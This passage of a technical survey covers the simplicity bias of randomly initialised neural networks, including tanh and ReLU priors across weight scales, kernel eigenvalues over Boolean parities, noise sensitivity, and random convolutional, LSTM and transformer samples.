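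Mingard and colleagues sampled their tanh network, which has ten hidden layers of 40 units, at weight scales from 1 to 8. They drew $10^8$ samples at each scale and coded the inputs as 0 and 1. At scale 1, the ranked frequencies followed Zipf's law and nearly matched those of a ReLU network. As the scale rose, the common functions became less probable and the curve flattened. At scales 4 and 8, no function appeared more than once.

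The distribution over complexity changed just as much. $P(K)$ was nearly flat at scale 1, but at scale 8 it rose steeply with complexity, and almost all the draws gave very complex functions. Adding layers strengthened the effect of large weights. A smaller experiment on 1,000 MNIST digits showed the same trend. In ten-layer networks with 200 units per layer, doubling the weight scale from 1 to 2 made labellings with a high critical sample ratio much more likely.

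The simplicity bias is still strong at scale 8, where Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This estimate is partly extrapolated, because it uses the same rough method that gave a range of 38 orders of magnitude at scale 1. The extrapolation is plausible because $P(K)$ also rose exponentially in a five-bit network with the same weight scale, where $10^8$ draws were enough to include the constant functions.

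Simple functions remain rare even if they are $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. The average probability is $3\times10^{-39}$, so each constant function has a probability of about $3\times10^{-14}$, and one of the two would appear about once in 17 trillion draws. If $P(K)$ were flat, one would appear about once in 50 draws. On an idealized complexity scale of 128 bits, the estimate corresponds to $P(f)$ falling roughly as $2^{-0.65K}$, while the number of functions grows as $2^K$. The total probability at each level of $K$ therefore grows as $2^{0.35K}$, so most of the probability falls on the most complex functions.

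Much of the remaining advantage probably comes from the bias terms. Mingard and colleagues increased them in proportion to the weights, so the correlation between outputs never falls to zero, however large the weights become. The preprint gives the ratio $\sigma_b/\sigma_w$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. In a very wide and deep network with $\sigma_w=8$, a ratio of 0.1 gives every pair of outputs a correlation of about 0.04. Over 128 outputs, that correlation gives each constant function about $10^{23}$ times the average probability, close to the published estimate. A ratio of 0.2 would make each constant function appear about nine times in $10^8$ draws, which did not happen.

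These figures are rough for layers of 40 units. If they are right, the bias that remains at scale 8 is mostly towards unbalanced functions, because when all outputs are equally correlated, a function's probability depends only on its number of ones. Comparing the probabilities of functions with the same number of ones at scale 8 would test this.

### Why ReLU networks barely change

Mingard and colleagues found that the prior of the ReLU network changed little across the same weight scales. In a ReLU network without bias terms, each layer multiplies both the variance and a small squared difference between two inputs by $\sigma_w^2/2$. These factors cancel in the correlation, so the network stays exactly on the boundary between order and chaos at every weight scale, and its correlations slowly approach 1 with depth.

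*Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) reached a similar classification by splitting the output of an infinitely wide random network into frequencies. It sorts activation functions into three regimes by the effect of depth, with ReLU in the intermediate one. In its numerical results, fewer than a handful of frequencies carried at least 99% of a ReLU network's variance, regardless of depth.

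### Different definitions of the weight scale

Weight scales reported in different papers are not always comparable. The table shows how several works would report a network that has $\sigma_w=2$ in this section's notation.

| Work | Quantity reported | Value for $\sigma_w=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Poole and colleagues | standard deviation × √width | 2 |
| Schoenholz and colleagues | variance × width | 4 |
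| Yang and Salman | variance × width | 4 |
| Mingard and colleagues | "standard deviation" | 2, if they divided by √width |
| Teney and colleagues | multiplier on a standard initialization | 2, between layers of equal width |

Mingard and colleagues describe their scale as the standard deviation of the weights and do not mention the width. If this were literally true, a standard deviation of 1 in layers of 40 units would mean $\sigma_w=\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. A ten-layer tanh network would then be deep in the chaotic regime, and its $P(K)$ could not be nearly flat, so they must have divided the standard deviation by the square root of the width.

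A reported weight variance is sometimes the variance of each weight, not $\sigma_w^2$. Valle Pérez and colleagues used weights with a variance of 2.5, which in a 40-unit layer corresponds to $\sigma_w=10$. This hardly affected their ReLU network, but the same variance with tanh units gives nearly random truth tables. The critical scale also depends on the activation function. Without bias terms, it is 1 for tanh and about 0.89 for erf, because erf has a slightly steeper slope at zero ($2/\sqrt\pi$).

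### Other components

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested a wider range of components. They treated a random network's outputs on a 64 × 64 grid of two-dimensional points as a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's average frequency, the average order of the polynomials that make it up, and how well Lempel-Ziv compression shrinks it. The three measures correlated closely.

ReLU networks gave simple pictures at every weight scale, and their complexity barely changed with depth. Smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish, gave slightly more complex pictures as weight scale or depth increased. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both. Layer width and the size of the bias terms made no difference.

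Three other components changed the typical complexity:

- Residual connections kept it near the lowest level for all activation functions.
- Layer normalization before each activation removed the effect of the weight scale. It resets the variance of the sums to 1 whatever the weights are. For a wide tanh network without bias terms, this amounts to fixing $\sigma_w$ at about 1.6, slightly inside the chaotic regime.
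- Gating, in which the network multiplies each unit's output by a second signal between 0 and 1, raised complexity, even with ReLU units. The gate saturates as weights grow, so the scaling argument that protects an ordinary ReLU network no longer applies.

Teney and colleagues also built a network that has no bias towards low frequencies. It has one layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one unit for each frequency, so random output weights give every frequency the same expected strength. Pictures of its output look like white noise, and the network was practically useless after training. Sampling this network is the continuous version of drawing truth tables uniformly. Most frequencies are high, so treating them all equally makes nearly every sample complex.

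In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the activation function best suited to a given task. They represented the activation function as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights, which prevented the activation function from adapting to one particular initialization.

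On image classification, the learned activation functions performed little better than ReLU. The search produced a curve very similar to GELU when it started from ReLU, and a wave-like function that worked as well as ReLU when it started from a flat line. The search made a clear difference when the network had to predict the image's class number as a quantity, which requires sharper jumps. The learned activation functions for this task were irregular, and the trained networks were more complex and more accurate than ReLU networks. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. These results are about trained networks, so they show where a simple prior suits the task but provide little evidence about the prior itself.

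### Are networks simple, or only their popular components?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these experiments. Mingard and colleagues say neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor. They treat tanh networks with large weights as an artificial case, useful as a control because practitioners do not normally train networks this way. Yang and Salman say this simplicity bias is not universal, and Teney and colleagues attribute it to ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalization. Teney and colleagues think these components became popular because researchers kept whatever worked on real data, which is mostly simple.

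Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The estimate of $10^{25}$ compares the probabilities of individual functions, and by that measure even the tanh network at scale 8 is strongly biased towards simplicity. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of typical samples, which corresponds to $P(K)$ and shows the same network to be biased towards complexity. Both descriptions are correct, but $P(K)$ is the relevant measure for predicting what a random network will compute.

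The measurements show that neural networks do not always favor simple functions, since the typical functions of a deep tanh network and the sine network are close to random. Yang and Salman proved that a weak form of simplicity bias, expressed through the eigenvalues of the kernel, holds for every fully connected network, but this weak form is compatible with a uniform prior. A uniform prior also satisfies the upper bound on $P(f)$, so neither result implies that every network's typical functions are simple.

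The case for an inbuilt bias is stronger for networks initialized as they usually are in practice. Common initialization schemes put tanh networks near the critical scale, where they have almost the same prior as ReLU networks. But Teney and colleagues point out that the signals inside a network can grow during training, which has the same effect as larger weights, so a tanh network that starts near the critical scale may not stay there.

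How components became popular is harder to test. The 2025 image results fit the idea that researchers found ReLU by trial and error, since the search ended close to GELU. They also count against treating ReLU as the only good answer, because the wave-like function did equally well. The evidence on components is limited, because the pictures come from two continuous inputs and the frequency score cannot detect collapse to a constant function. A more direct test of which components produce the bias would be to sample Boolean functions from gated, normalized and residual networks at matched weight scales and plot $P(K)$ with the constant functions removed.

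## Calculating the bias from kernel eigenvalues

For inputs coded as −1 and +1, a sum of $n+1$ terms gives part of a wide network's prior without sampling. This part is the average strength of each kind of pattern in the network's output, from constants through single bits to parities of many bits. Yang and Salman used the sum in 2019 to explain why some random networks favour simple functions and others do not.

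### Writing a function as a sum of parities

A parity $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i$ multiplies together the input bits in a set $S$. With −1/+1 coding it equals +1 when an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. There are $2^n$ parities, one for each set, and the empty set gives the constant 1. Every function on the $2^n$ inputs is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } f(x)\,\chi_S(x)$$

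This is the Fourier expansion of $f$. The textbook treatment *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as rewriting the truth table in a new set of coordinates. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$$

The degree of a parity is the number of bits in it, so this expansion has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. If the outputs are also coded as −1 and +1, the squared coefficients add up to 1. For majority, 3/4 of this total weight is at degree 1 and 1/4 is at degree 3.

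The shares are more informative than the highest degree alone. The function that gives 1 only if all seven bits are 1 has degree 7, but its degree-7 term has a squared coefficient of 1/4,096, and 97% of its weight is on the constant. The shares also determine the average sensitivity, which is the sum of each degree times its share. For majority, it is $1\times\tfrac34 + 3\times\tfrac14 = 1.5$.

### Parities as eigenvectors

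The kernel of a wide network on $n$ bits is a $2^n \times 2^n$ table of covariances. When the bits are written as −1/+1, all input vectors have the same length, so the covariance depends only on the inner product, and $K(x,y) = \Phi(x\cdot y/n)$ for some function $\Phi$. An eigenvector of the kernel is a nonzero function $f$ for which the average of $K(x,y)f(x)$ over all $x$ equals $\lambda f(y)$ for every $y$, where the constant $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue.

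Every parity is an eigenvector. To see this, let $z$ be the string with $z_i = x_iy_i$. The inner product $x\cdot y$ is the sum of the $z_i$, and $\chi_S(x) = \chi_S(z)\,\chi_S(y)$ because $y_i^2=1$. As $x$ runs through all inputs, so does $z$, and therefore

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } K(x,y)\,\chi_S(x) = \chi_S(y)\times\text{average over } z \text{ of } \Phi\Big(\frac1n\sum_i z_i\Big)\chi_S(z)$$

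The last factor does not depend on $y$, so it is the eigenvalue. It depends on the number of bits in $S$ but not on which bits they are, so the $2^n$ parities have only $n+1$ different eigenvalues, one for each degree $k$. Grouping the inputs by the number $r$ of bits equal to −1 gives

$$\mu_k = 2^{-n}\sum_{r=0}^{n} C_k(r)\,\Phi\Big(1-\frac{2r}{n}\Big), \qquad C_k(r) = \sum_j (-1)^j\binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{r-j}$$

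where $C_k(r)$ is the sum of a degree-$k$ parity over the inputs in group $r$.

The output of a very wide random network is a sum of all the parities, and the coefficient of each parity of degree $k$ is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance equal to the eigenvalue $\mu_k$. Yang and Salman call the share of the output's variance that comes from degree $k$ the fractional variance. It equals $\mu_k$ times the number of parities of degree $k$, divided by the output's variance.

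### Three bits and one hidden layer

This example uses a network with three input bits, one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, with the kernel scaled so that each output has variance 1. Two inputs can have a correlation of 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, and the arc-cosine formula turns these into kernel values of 1, 0.503, 0.170 and 0. The table lists the multipliers $C_k(r)$ for each value. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the kernel values times their multipliers, divided by 8.

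| Degree | × 1 | × 0.503 | × 0.170 | × 0 | Eigenvalue | Parities | Fractional variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.377 | 1 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.167 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.041 | 3 | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The zero at degree 3 is exact. A ReLU unit with weighted sum $z$ computes $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$. Without bias terms, flipping every input bit changes the sign of $z$ but leaves $|z|$ the same. The network's output is therefore a linear function of the inputs plus a function that does not change when all the bits are flipped. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ changes sign when all the bits are flipped and is not linear, so it cannot appear in the output.

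So this network can never compute three-bit parity after thresholding, however many hidden units it has. If the output had the same sign as $x_1x_2x_3$ on every input, the average of the output times $x_1x_2x_3$, which is the coefficient of $x_1x_2x_3$, would be positive instead of zero. The same argument rules out parity on any odd number of bits, three or more. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that one hidden layer can express every Boolean function, because that construction uses bias terms.

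The gap also affects training. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) proved the corresponding result for inputs on a sphere and trained a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units on 51 points from the curve $\cos 3\theta$. The network fitted all the points by combining even frequencies, but its predictions between the points were badly wrong.

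A second hidden layer removes the zero, and the fractional variances for three bits become 55%, 33%, 11% and 0.9%. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) shows that, in general, for inputs on a sphere, random bias terms fill such gaps, and so does a second hidden layer if the activation function is neither even nor odd. One-layer GELU networks have the same gap as ReLU networks because GELU's odd part is also linear. Tanh is odd, so tanh networks without bias terms lack every even degree at any depth.

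### Why eigenvalues fall with degree

Yang and Salman proved that for any fully connected network on −1/+1 inputs,

$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \dots \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \dots$$

The proof uses the power series $\Phi(c) = a_0 + a_1c + a_2c^2 + \dots$, which has no negative coefficients. It is therefore enough to check the ordering for each power $c^t$ separately.

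A random walk shows why the ordering holds. Start at one corner of the $n$-dimensional cube and flip a randomly chosen bit, $t$ times in a row. The eigenvalue that $c^t$ gives to degree $k$ is the probability of ending at one particular corner $k$ flips away from the start. After an even number of steps the walk can only be an even number of flips away, and it is more likely to be at any one near corner than at any one far corner. The same goes for odd numbers. For one ReLU layer without bias terms,

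$$\Phi(c) = \frac1\pi + \frac c2 + \frac{c^2}{2\pi} + \frac{c^4}{24\pi} + \dots$$

The only odd power is $c$, which corresponds to a single step. A single step cannot reach a corner three flips away, so we get the zero again.

This is the weak simplicity bias mentioned in the previous section. It holds even if all the eigenvalues are equal, or if the eigenvalue for degree 1 is larger than the one for degree 0. It orders the eigenvalues of individual parities, but there are more parities at each higher degree up to the middle, so the fractional variance can be largest at a middle degree.

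As inputs get longer, the fractional variance of degree $k$ approaches $a_k/\Phi(1)$, the share of the $k$-th coefficient in the series. Yang and Salman proved that the limit is the same for inputs drawn from a sphere or a normal distribution as for inputs from the cube. The shares are already fairly close to their limits at seven bits, where one ReLU layer gives degrees 0, 1 and 2 shares of 34%, 50% and 15%, compared with limits of 32%, 50% and 16%.

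The theorem does not cover inputs coded as 0 and 1. Strings with more ones then have larger norms, so the covariance depends on the norms of the inputs as well as their inner product, and the parities are generally not eigenvectors. Yang and Salman repeated their sampling experiment with this coding and reported the same conclusions.

### Activation function and depth

The next table gives fractional variances for seven-bit inputs and very wide networks without bias terms. The last column is the limit that an erf network with $\sigma_w=2$ approaches as layers are added.

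| Degree | Parities | ReLU, 1 layer | ReLU, 2 layers | erf, 2 layers, $\sigma_w=2$ | erf, many layers, $\sigma_w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 50% | 31% | 77% | 11% |
| 2 | 21 | 15% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 0 | 2.4% | 19% | 55% |
| 4 | 35 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | 0 | 0.2% | 4% | 33% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

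These spectra account for Yang and Salman's sampling results, described in the previous section. Their ReLU network had bias terms with the same variance as the weights ($\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=2$), which raised the share of variance at degree 0 above 80%, so a typical output was almost constant and one function dominated the sample. Samples from their erf network with $\sigma_w=2$ never repeated a function, although more than three quarters of the variance in such a network is at degree 1. That variance is spread over seven independent coefficients instead of one, so the network mostly behaves like a perceptron with random weights, which can compute many different functions.

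The spectrum becomes flat only at large depth. In the 32-layer erf network from the previous section, all the odd-degree eigenvalues are equal. Most of the variance is then at degrees 3 and 5 because most odd-degree parities have those degrees.

Mingard and colleagues replied in an appendix to their 2019 paper that this setting lies deep in the chaotic regime, where depth removes every bias except the symmetry that an odd activation function imposes. They give the setting as a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = 4$, while Yang and Salman used a variance of 4, but both values are in the chaotic regime. When they sampled seven-bit tanh networks, the bias weakened with depth in the chaotic regime, and the trivial functions gained probability in the ordered regime.

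The reply explains the flat spectrum but does not dispute it. In the tanh experiments, increasing depth eventually makes the prior either unbiased or too biased.

Before that point, depth can strengthen the higher degrees of a ReLU network. In the table, adding a second layer raises the share of degree 3 from zero to 2.4% and lowers that of degree 1. With more layers, every share except the constant's falls towards zero, so each degree above 0 has a depth at which its share peaks. Yang and Salman calculated spectra for 128-bit inputs, degrees 0 to 8 and up to 128 layers, and found that higher degrees peak at greater depths. The effect was much stronger for erf than for ReLU.

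They tested this by training ReLU networks with 0 to 10 hidden layers, each 1,000 units wide, on random polynomials of a fixed degree. When they trained only the last layer, the depth that gave the lowest error increased with the polynomial's degree. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the best depth was 1 when they trained only the last layer and about 5 when they trained every layer. The spectrum roughly predicted these results. A larger fractional variance generally went with a lower error, but the relationship depended on the degree and on how many layers they trained.

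Depth has less effect on the eigenvalues at very high degrees. Holzmüller and Schölpple proved that on a sphere, the eigenvalues of a ReLU network with bias terms fall as the same power of the degree at any depth. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, they eventually fall faster than any power. These results are compatible with the flat erf spectrum because they describe the tail at a fixed depth, and a network with seven input bits has only eight distinct eigenvalues, too few to have a tail.

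### After the threshold

All these figures describe the network's output before the threshold turns it into a bit. Thresholding creates new high-degree terms. For example, a bias-free ReLU layer on three bits can compute the majority vote, whose expansion contains $-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$, although the layer's output before the threshold never contains that product.

The average Fourier weights of the resulting Boolean function can still be calculated. If two outputs have correlation $c$, the average product of their signs is $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin c$. This is another function of the inner product, so the same finite sum applies to it. For the two-layer ReLU network on seven bits:

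| Degree | Output before threshold | Boolean function | Truth table filled in at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 35% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 31% | 26% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 13% | 17% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 10% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 7.4% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.08% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 0.14% | 0.8% |

The threshold moves weight to higher degrees, but the Boolean functions are still much simpler than random ones by this measure. Multiplying each degree by its share of the weight and adding the results gives an average sensitivity of 1.45, matching the direct calculation from neighbouring inputs.

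The shares also determine how a function responds to noise. If each input bit flips independently with probability $\delta$, the output changes with probability

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\sum_k (1-2\delta)^k\, W_k$$

where $W_k$ is the share of degree $k$. At $\delta=0.1$ this gives 12% for the two-layer network and 26% for random truth tables. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied this response for thresholded fully connected and convolutional networks with Gaussian weights. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) used the link between noise and degree in the other direction. It found that random networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by discrete pulses, are stable under noise, and concluded that most of their Fourier weight lies on parities of a small fraction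 of the bits.

### What the spectrum leaves out

In the infinite-width limit, the eigenvalues determine the kernel, and the kernel determines the probability $P(f)$ of every function, but computing $P(f)$ from the kernel still requires the 128-dimensional orthant probability, which has no formula. The 0.14% at degree 7 is an average weight, not the probability of drawing parity, which is far lower. Most of that weight comes from the small parity components of many different functions.

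At finite width, parities are still eigenvectors of the covariance, because flipping the sign of an input bit has the same effect as flipping the signs of its weights, which are distributed symmetrically about zero. But the outputs are no longer jointly normal, so the covariance and its spectrum do not determine the probabilities of functions. For example, the covariance of the three-bit perceptron from an earlier section has only a degree-1 component whether the weights are uniform or Gaussian, so both versions have the same spectrum. Yet Gaussian weights make the copying functions more probable, as calculated earlier.

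The eigenvalues also do not measure description length. A linear function with seven unrelated weights has degree 1, but specifying it takes seven numbers. The parity of all seven bits has a short rule, but its eigenvalue is the smallest among the odd degrees. Networks can also compute parity with few units. For bits coded as ±1, the product $ab$ equals $\tfrac12|a+b| - \tfrac12|a-b|$, which takes four ReLU units. Multiplying the bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, gives the parity of $k$ bits in about $\log_2 k$ layers.

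Recent work measures how costly this mismatch is for a learner with a fixed kernel. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) studied kernel regression, which describes the training of very wide networks under certain conditions. It assigns each eigenvector a learnability between 0 and 1, and proves that the learnabilities add up to at most the number $m$ of training examples. By Yang and Salman's ordering, when $n$ is odd the full parity is the least learnable of the $2^{n-1}$ odd-degree parities, so its learnability is at most $m/2^{n-1}$ and the mean squared error is at least

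$$\Big(1-\frac{m}{2^{n-1}}\Big)^2$$

For seven bits, bringing the error down to 0.25 takes at least 32 of the 128 examples. For 21 bits, it takes over 500,000 examples with any kernel that depends only on the inner product of the inputs.

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for parities of only $k$ bits out of $n$. For fixed $k$, the eigenvalue shrinks like $n^{-k}$, so kernel regression needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $n^k$. A ReLU network with a number of units proportional to $k$ can represent the same function. The kernel spreads its variance equally over all sets of $k$ bits, while a network that changes its hidden layers during training can in principle learn which set matters.

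## Repeating the experiment with convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

Almost all published counts of $P(f)$ come from fully connected networks, which receive their whole input at once as a list of numbers. Most networks used in practice have more structure. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, a recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and a transformer, the architecture of current language models, lets each position in a sequence take in information from the others. Drawing these networks' weights at random is just as easy, but recording the resulting function is harder because people build them for long inputs.

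### Working without a truth table

A truth table for 20-bit strings has 1,048,576 entries, and there are about $10^{315{,}653}$ functions of 20 bits. At 100 bits, even one truth table would be too long to store. Researchers therefore replace Lempel-Ziv complexity with measures they can estimate by averaging over sampled inputs. For average sensitivity, they draw perhaps 10,000 random strings, flip each bit of each string separately, and record how often the output changes. The estimated share of flips that change the output then has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. For images, they can use the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a differently classified input close by.

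This procedure cannot estimate $P(f)$. Two networks that agree on 10,000 strings may disagree on the other million, so we cannot tell whether the same function has come up twice. A histogram of sensitivities over many random networks corresponds to the complexity distribution $P(K)$, with sensitivity as the measure of complexity.

The architecture also affects the symmetries of the prior. A function and its negation are still equally likely, because reversing the sign of the output layer turns one into the other. Checking that they appear about equally often is therefore still a valid test of the code. Reordering the input bits leaves the prior unchanged only in some architectures. In a recurrent network, the first symbol passes through more updates than the last, so the function that outputs the first bit and the one that outputs the last can have different probabilities. A transformer adds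 a position vector to the embedding of each symbol. Swapping two positions doesn't change the prior if these vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution, but it can if they are fixed.

### Convolutional networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a four-layer convolutional network with 200 ReLU filters per layer. They chose 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10, drew 250 sets of weights, and recorded how each network labelled the images. With $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, they could not estimate probabilities by counting repeats. Instead, they calculated the probability of each labelling with the Gaussian-process approximation for convolutional networks and plotted it against the critical sample ratio, a measure of complexity. Simpler labellings were more probable, and the correlation was strong.

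The result extends the probability–complexity plot to realistic inputs, but it is weaker than the Boolean version. The probabilities depend on expectation propagation, which is better at ranking labellings by probability than at measuring how much their probabilities differ. All 250 labellings came from random networks, so a simple labelling that such networks rarely produce had almost no chance of appearing. Class imbalance could also explain much of the correlation.

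The same paper contains figures that allow a comparison between convolutional and fully connected priors, although Valle Pérez and colleagues published them for another purpose. They calculated upper bounds on test error from the prior probability $P(S)$ of the correct labels on $m = 10{,}000$ training images. The bound on the error $\epsilon$ is

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

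where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Solving for $P(S)$ with $\delta = 0.05$, a choice that hardly matters, gives these rough values:

| Images (two classes) | Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | Convolutional, 4 layers | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | $10^{-800}$ | $10^{-620}$ | $10^{-3010}$ |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | $10^{-900}$ | $10^{-830}$ | $10^{-3010}$ |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | $10^{-3160}$ | $10^{-2880}$ | $10^{-3010}$ |

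The convolutional network gives the correct labels a higher probability on all three datasets. For the photographs, the fully connected network gives them a lower probability than coin flips would. The comparison is only rough, because the two networks had different weight variances and both sets of figures contain errors from expectation propagation. When Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the probability of the labels, $P(S)$, fell by many orders of magnitude for both networks.

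The experiments in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* avoid the Gaussian approximation. They use small convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk tends to reject moves towards combinations with high estimated counts, so it eventually visits all combinations about equally often, and the estimate settles. Among the settings that fit every training image, the volume falls off steeply on both sides of a single most common test accuracy. The method measures volumes at finite width, but it groups together all functions with the same accuracy. It also gives only relative volumes, because the walk stays in a narrow range near perfect training accuracy.

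No one seems to have published a sampling estimate of $P(f)$ for a convolutional network on Boolean inputs. The experiment is feasible, since a Boolean function of a 3 × 3 black-and-white image has nine inputs and a truth table of 512 entries. But if Zipf's law held, the functions frequent enough to measure with $10^8$ draws would account for only about 4% of the total probability.

### Random transformers and random LSTMs

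*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* is the starting point for sequence models. In it, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network that carries a memory from symbol to symbol and uses gates to control what it keeps. Most of their tests used strings of 20 bits. For each combination of depth and width, they drew between 75 and 1,000 networks and estimated the share of single-bit flips that change the output. This share is about 1/2 for a function whose outputs are chosen by coin flips.

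They drew the weights from four distributions. Two gave large weights, either uniform between −10 and 10 or Gaussian with standard deviation 10. The other two were the uniform and Gaussian forms of Xavier initialization, a standard scheme that makes the weights smaller in wider layers. With large weights, the transformers' sensitivities clustered at very low values, while the LSTMs' were spread over much higher values, though still below 1/2. With Xavier initialization, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

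This pattern resembles the difference between ReLU and tanh networks. An LSTM uses tanh and gates, and large weights make fully connected networks with those components compute complex functions. A standard deviation of 10 in a layer of 64 units corresponds to $\sigma_w = 80$ in the notation used for tanh networks, far inside the chaotic regime, while Xavier initialization corresponds to $\sigma_w$ of about 1. Much of the gap between random LSTMs and random transformers therefore probably reflects how each responds to large weights. The gap under Xavier initialization is a better guide to how the networks differ when people start training them.

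When weights were drawn from a uniform distribution, adding layers made sensitive functions more likely, but even 12-layer transformers were less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers became less sensitive as they got wider or as the strings got longer. The sensitivity of LSTMs changed little with width and stayed high for strings of up to 200 bits.

Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, which combines information across positions in a transformer. For each position, the network computes a score for every position, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. When the scores are very large, one position receives nearly all the weight. Random transformers with large parameters behaved much like this, and earlier theory had shown that transformers that always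 attend to a single position can compute only functions of low average sensitivity. When the scores are smaller, attention averages over many positions, so flipping one bit changes the average only slightly. In both cases, most single-bit flips should have little effect on the output.

None of these histograms separates a preference for simple rules from collapse, because a constant function has a sensitivity of 0.

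### Short strings and parity

Bhattamishra and colleagues also sampled 200,000 transformers and 200,000 LSTMs and evaluated them on seven-bit strings, where they could write out the whole truth table. They drew the weights from a uniform distribution and used depths from 1 to 8 and widths from 8 to 768. In both architectures, sensitivity correlated with entropy, critical sample ratio and the size of the smallest formula. They plotted distributions of these measures but did not report how often individual functions appeared.

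The LSTM experiment measured the frequency of one function, parity on five-bit strings. Among 10 million random LSTMs with two layers of eight units, parity came up about once in 30,000 draws. A uniform choice among the $2^{32}$ functions would give parity or its negation once in about 2 billion draws, so random LSTMs compute parity at least 70,000 times as often. This count estimates $P(f)$ directly, with an error of about 5%.

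The same search over 10 million transformers found none that computed parity, so parity's probability is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$ at 95% confidence, at least a hundred times lower than in the LSTM. The search cannot show that transformers are biased against parity relative to a uniform choice of function, because this upper limit is still over a thousand times the average probability of a five-bit function.

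Random LSTMs readily produce the parity of all five bits, which is as sensitive as a Boolean function can be. This is surprising because random ten-layer tanh networks never produced even "the last two bits are the same" in $10^8$ draws. A likely reason for the difference is that an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. To compute parity, it only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1, and weights that do this reliably will work for a string of any length. A recurrent network's prior may therefore favour rules that a small machine can carry out step by step, even if those rules are very sensitive. Testing this would require counts at several string lengths, but the published figure covers only five bits.

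### Transformers on ever longer strings

The low sensitivity of random transformers has a mathematical explanation, at least for very long strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that reads its answer from a marker at the end of the string. To compute a function, it must output at least a fixed margin $\xi$ when the answer is 1 and at most $-\xi$ when the answer is 0. Its weights come from a bounded region and stay the same for strings of every length $N$.

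Bounded weights keep the attention scores bounded, so no position can receive more than a fixed multiple of $1/N$ of the attention. Flipping one bit therefore changes the vector at the end marker by an amount that shrinks like $1/N$. Only layer normalization can magnify the change enough to compensate. For a vector whose entries have variance $\sigma^2$, it subtracts the mean and divides by

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$$

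where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If $\epsilon$ is positive, each normalization can magnify a difference by at most $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Flipping a bit then changes the output by at most $C/N$, where $C$ does not depend on the length. The answer changes only if the output moves by at least $2\xi$, so once $N$ exceeds $C/(2\xi)$ no flip can change any answer, and the network computes a constant function. Kövér and colleagues also bound the number of functions that the architecture can compute at any one length. Weight settings that compute different functions must lie at least a certain distance apart, so only a limited number of them fit in a bounded region. This limit is the same for all $N$, while the number of Boolean functions grows as $2^{2^N}$.

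If $\epsilon$ is zero, the magnification has no upper limit, because the entries of a vector can be almost equal. Kövér and colleagues proved that this is rarely a problem for random weights:

1. The last bias vector in each layer adds independent random numbers to the $D$ entries of the vector. For the variance to be tiny, the entries must nearly coincide, which has a probability proportional to the $(D-1)$th power of the allowed spread.
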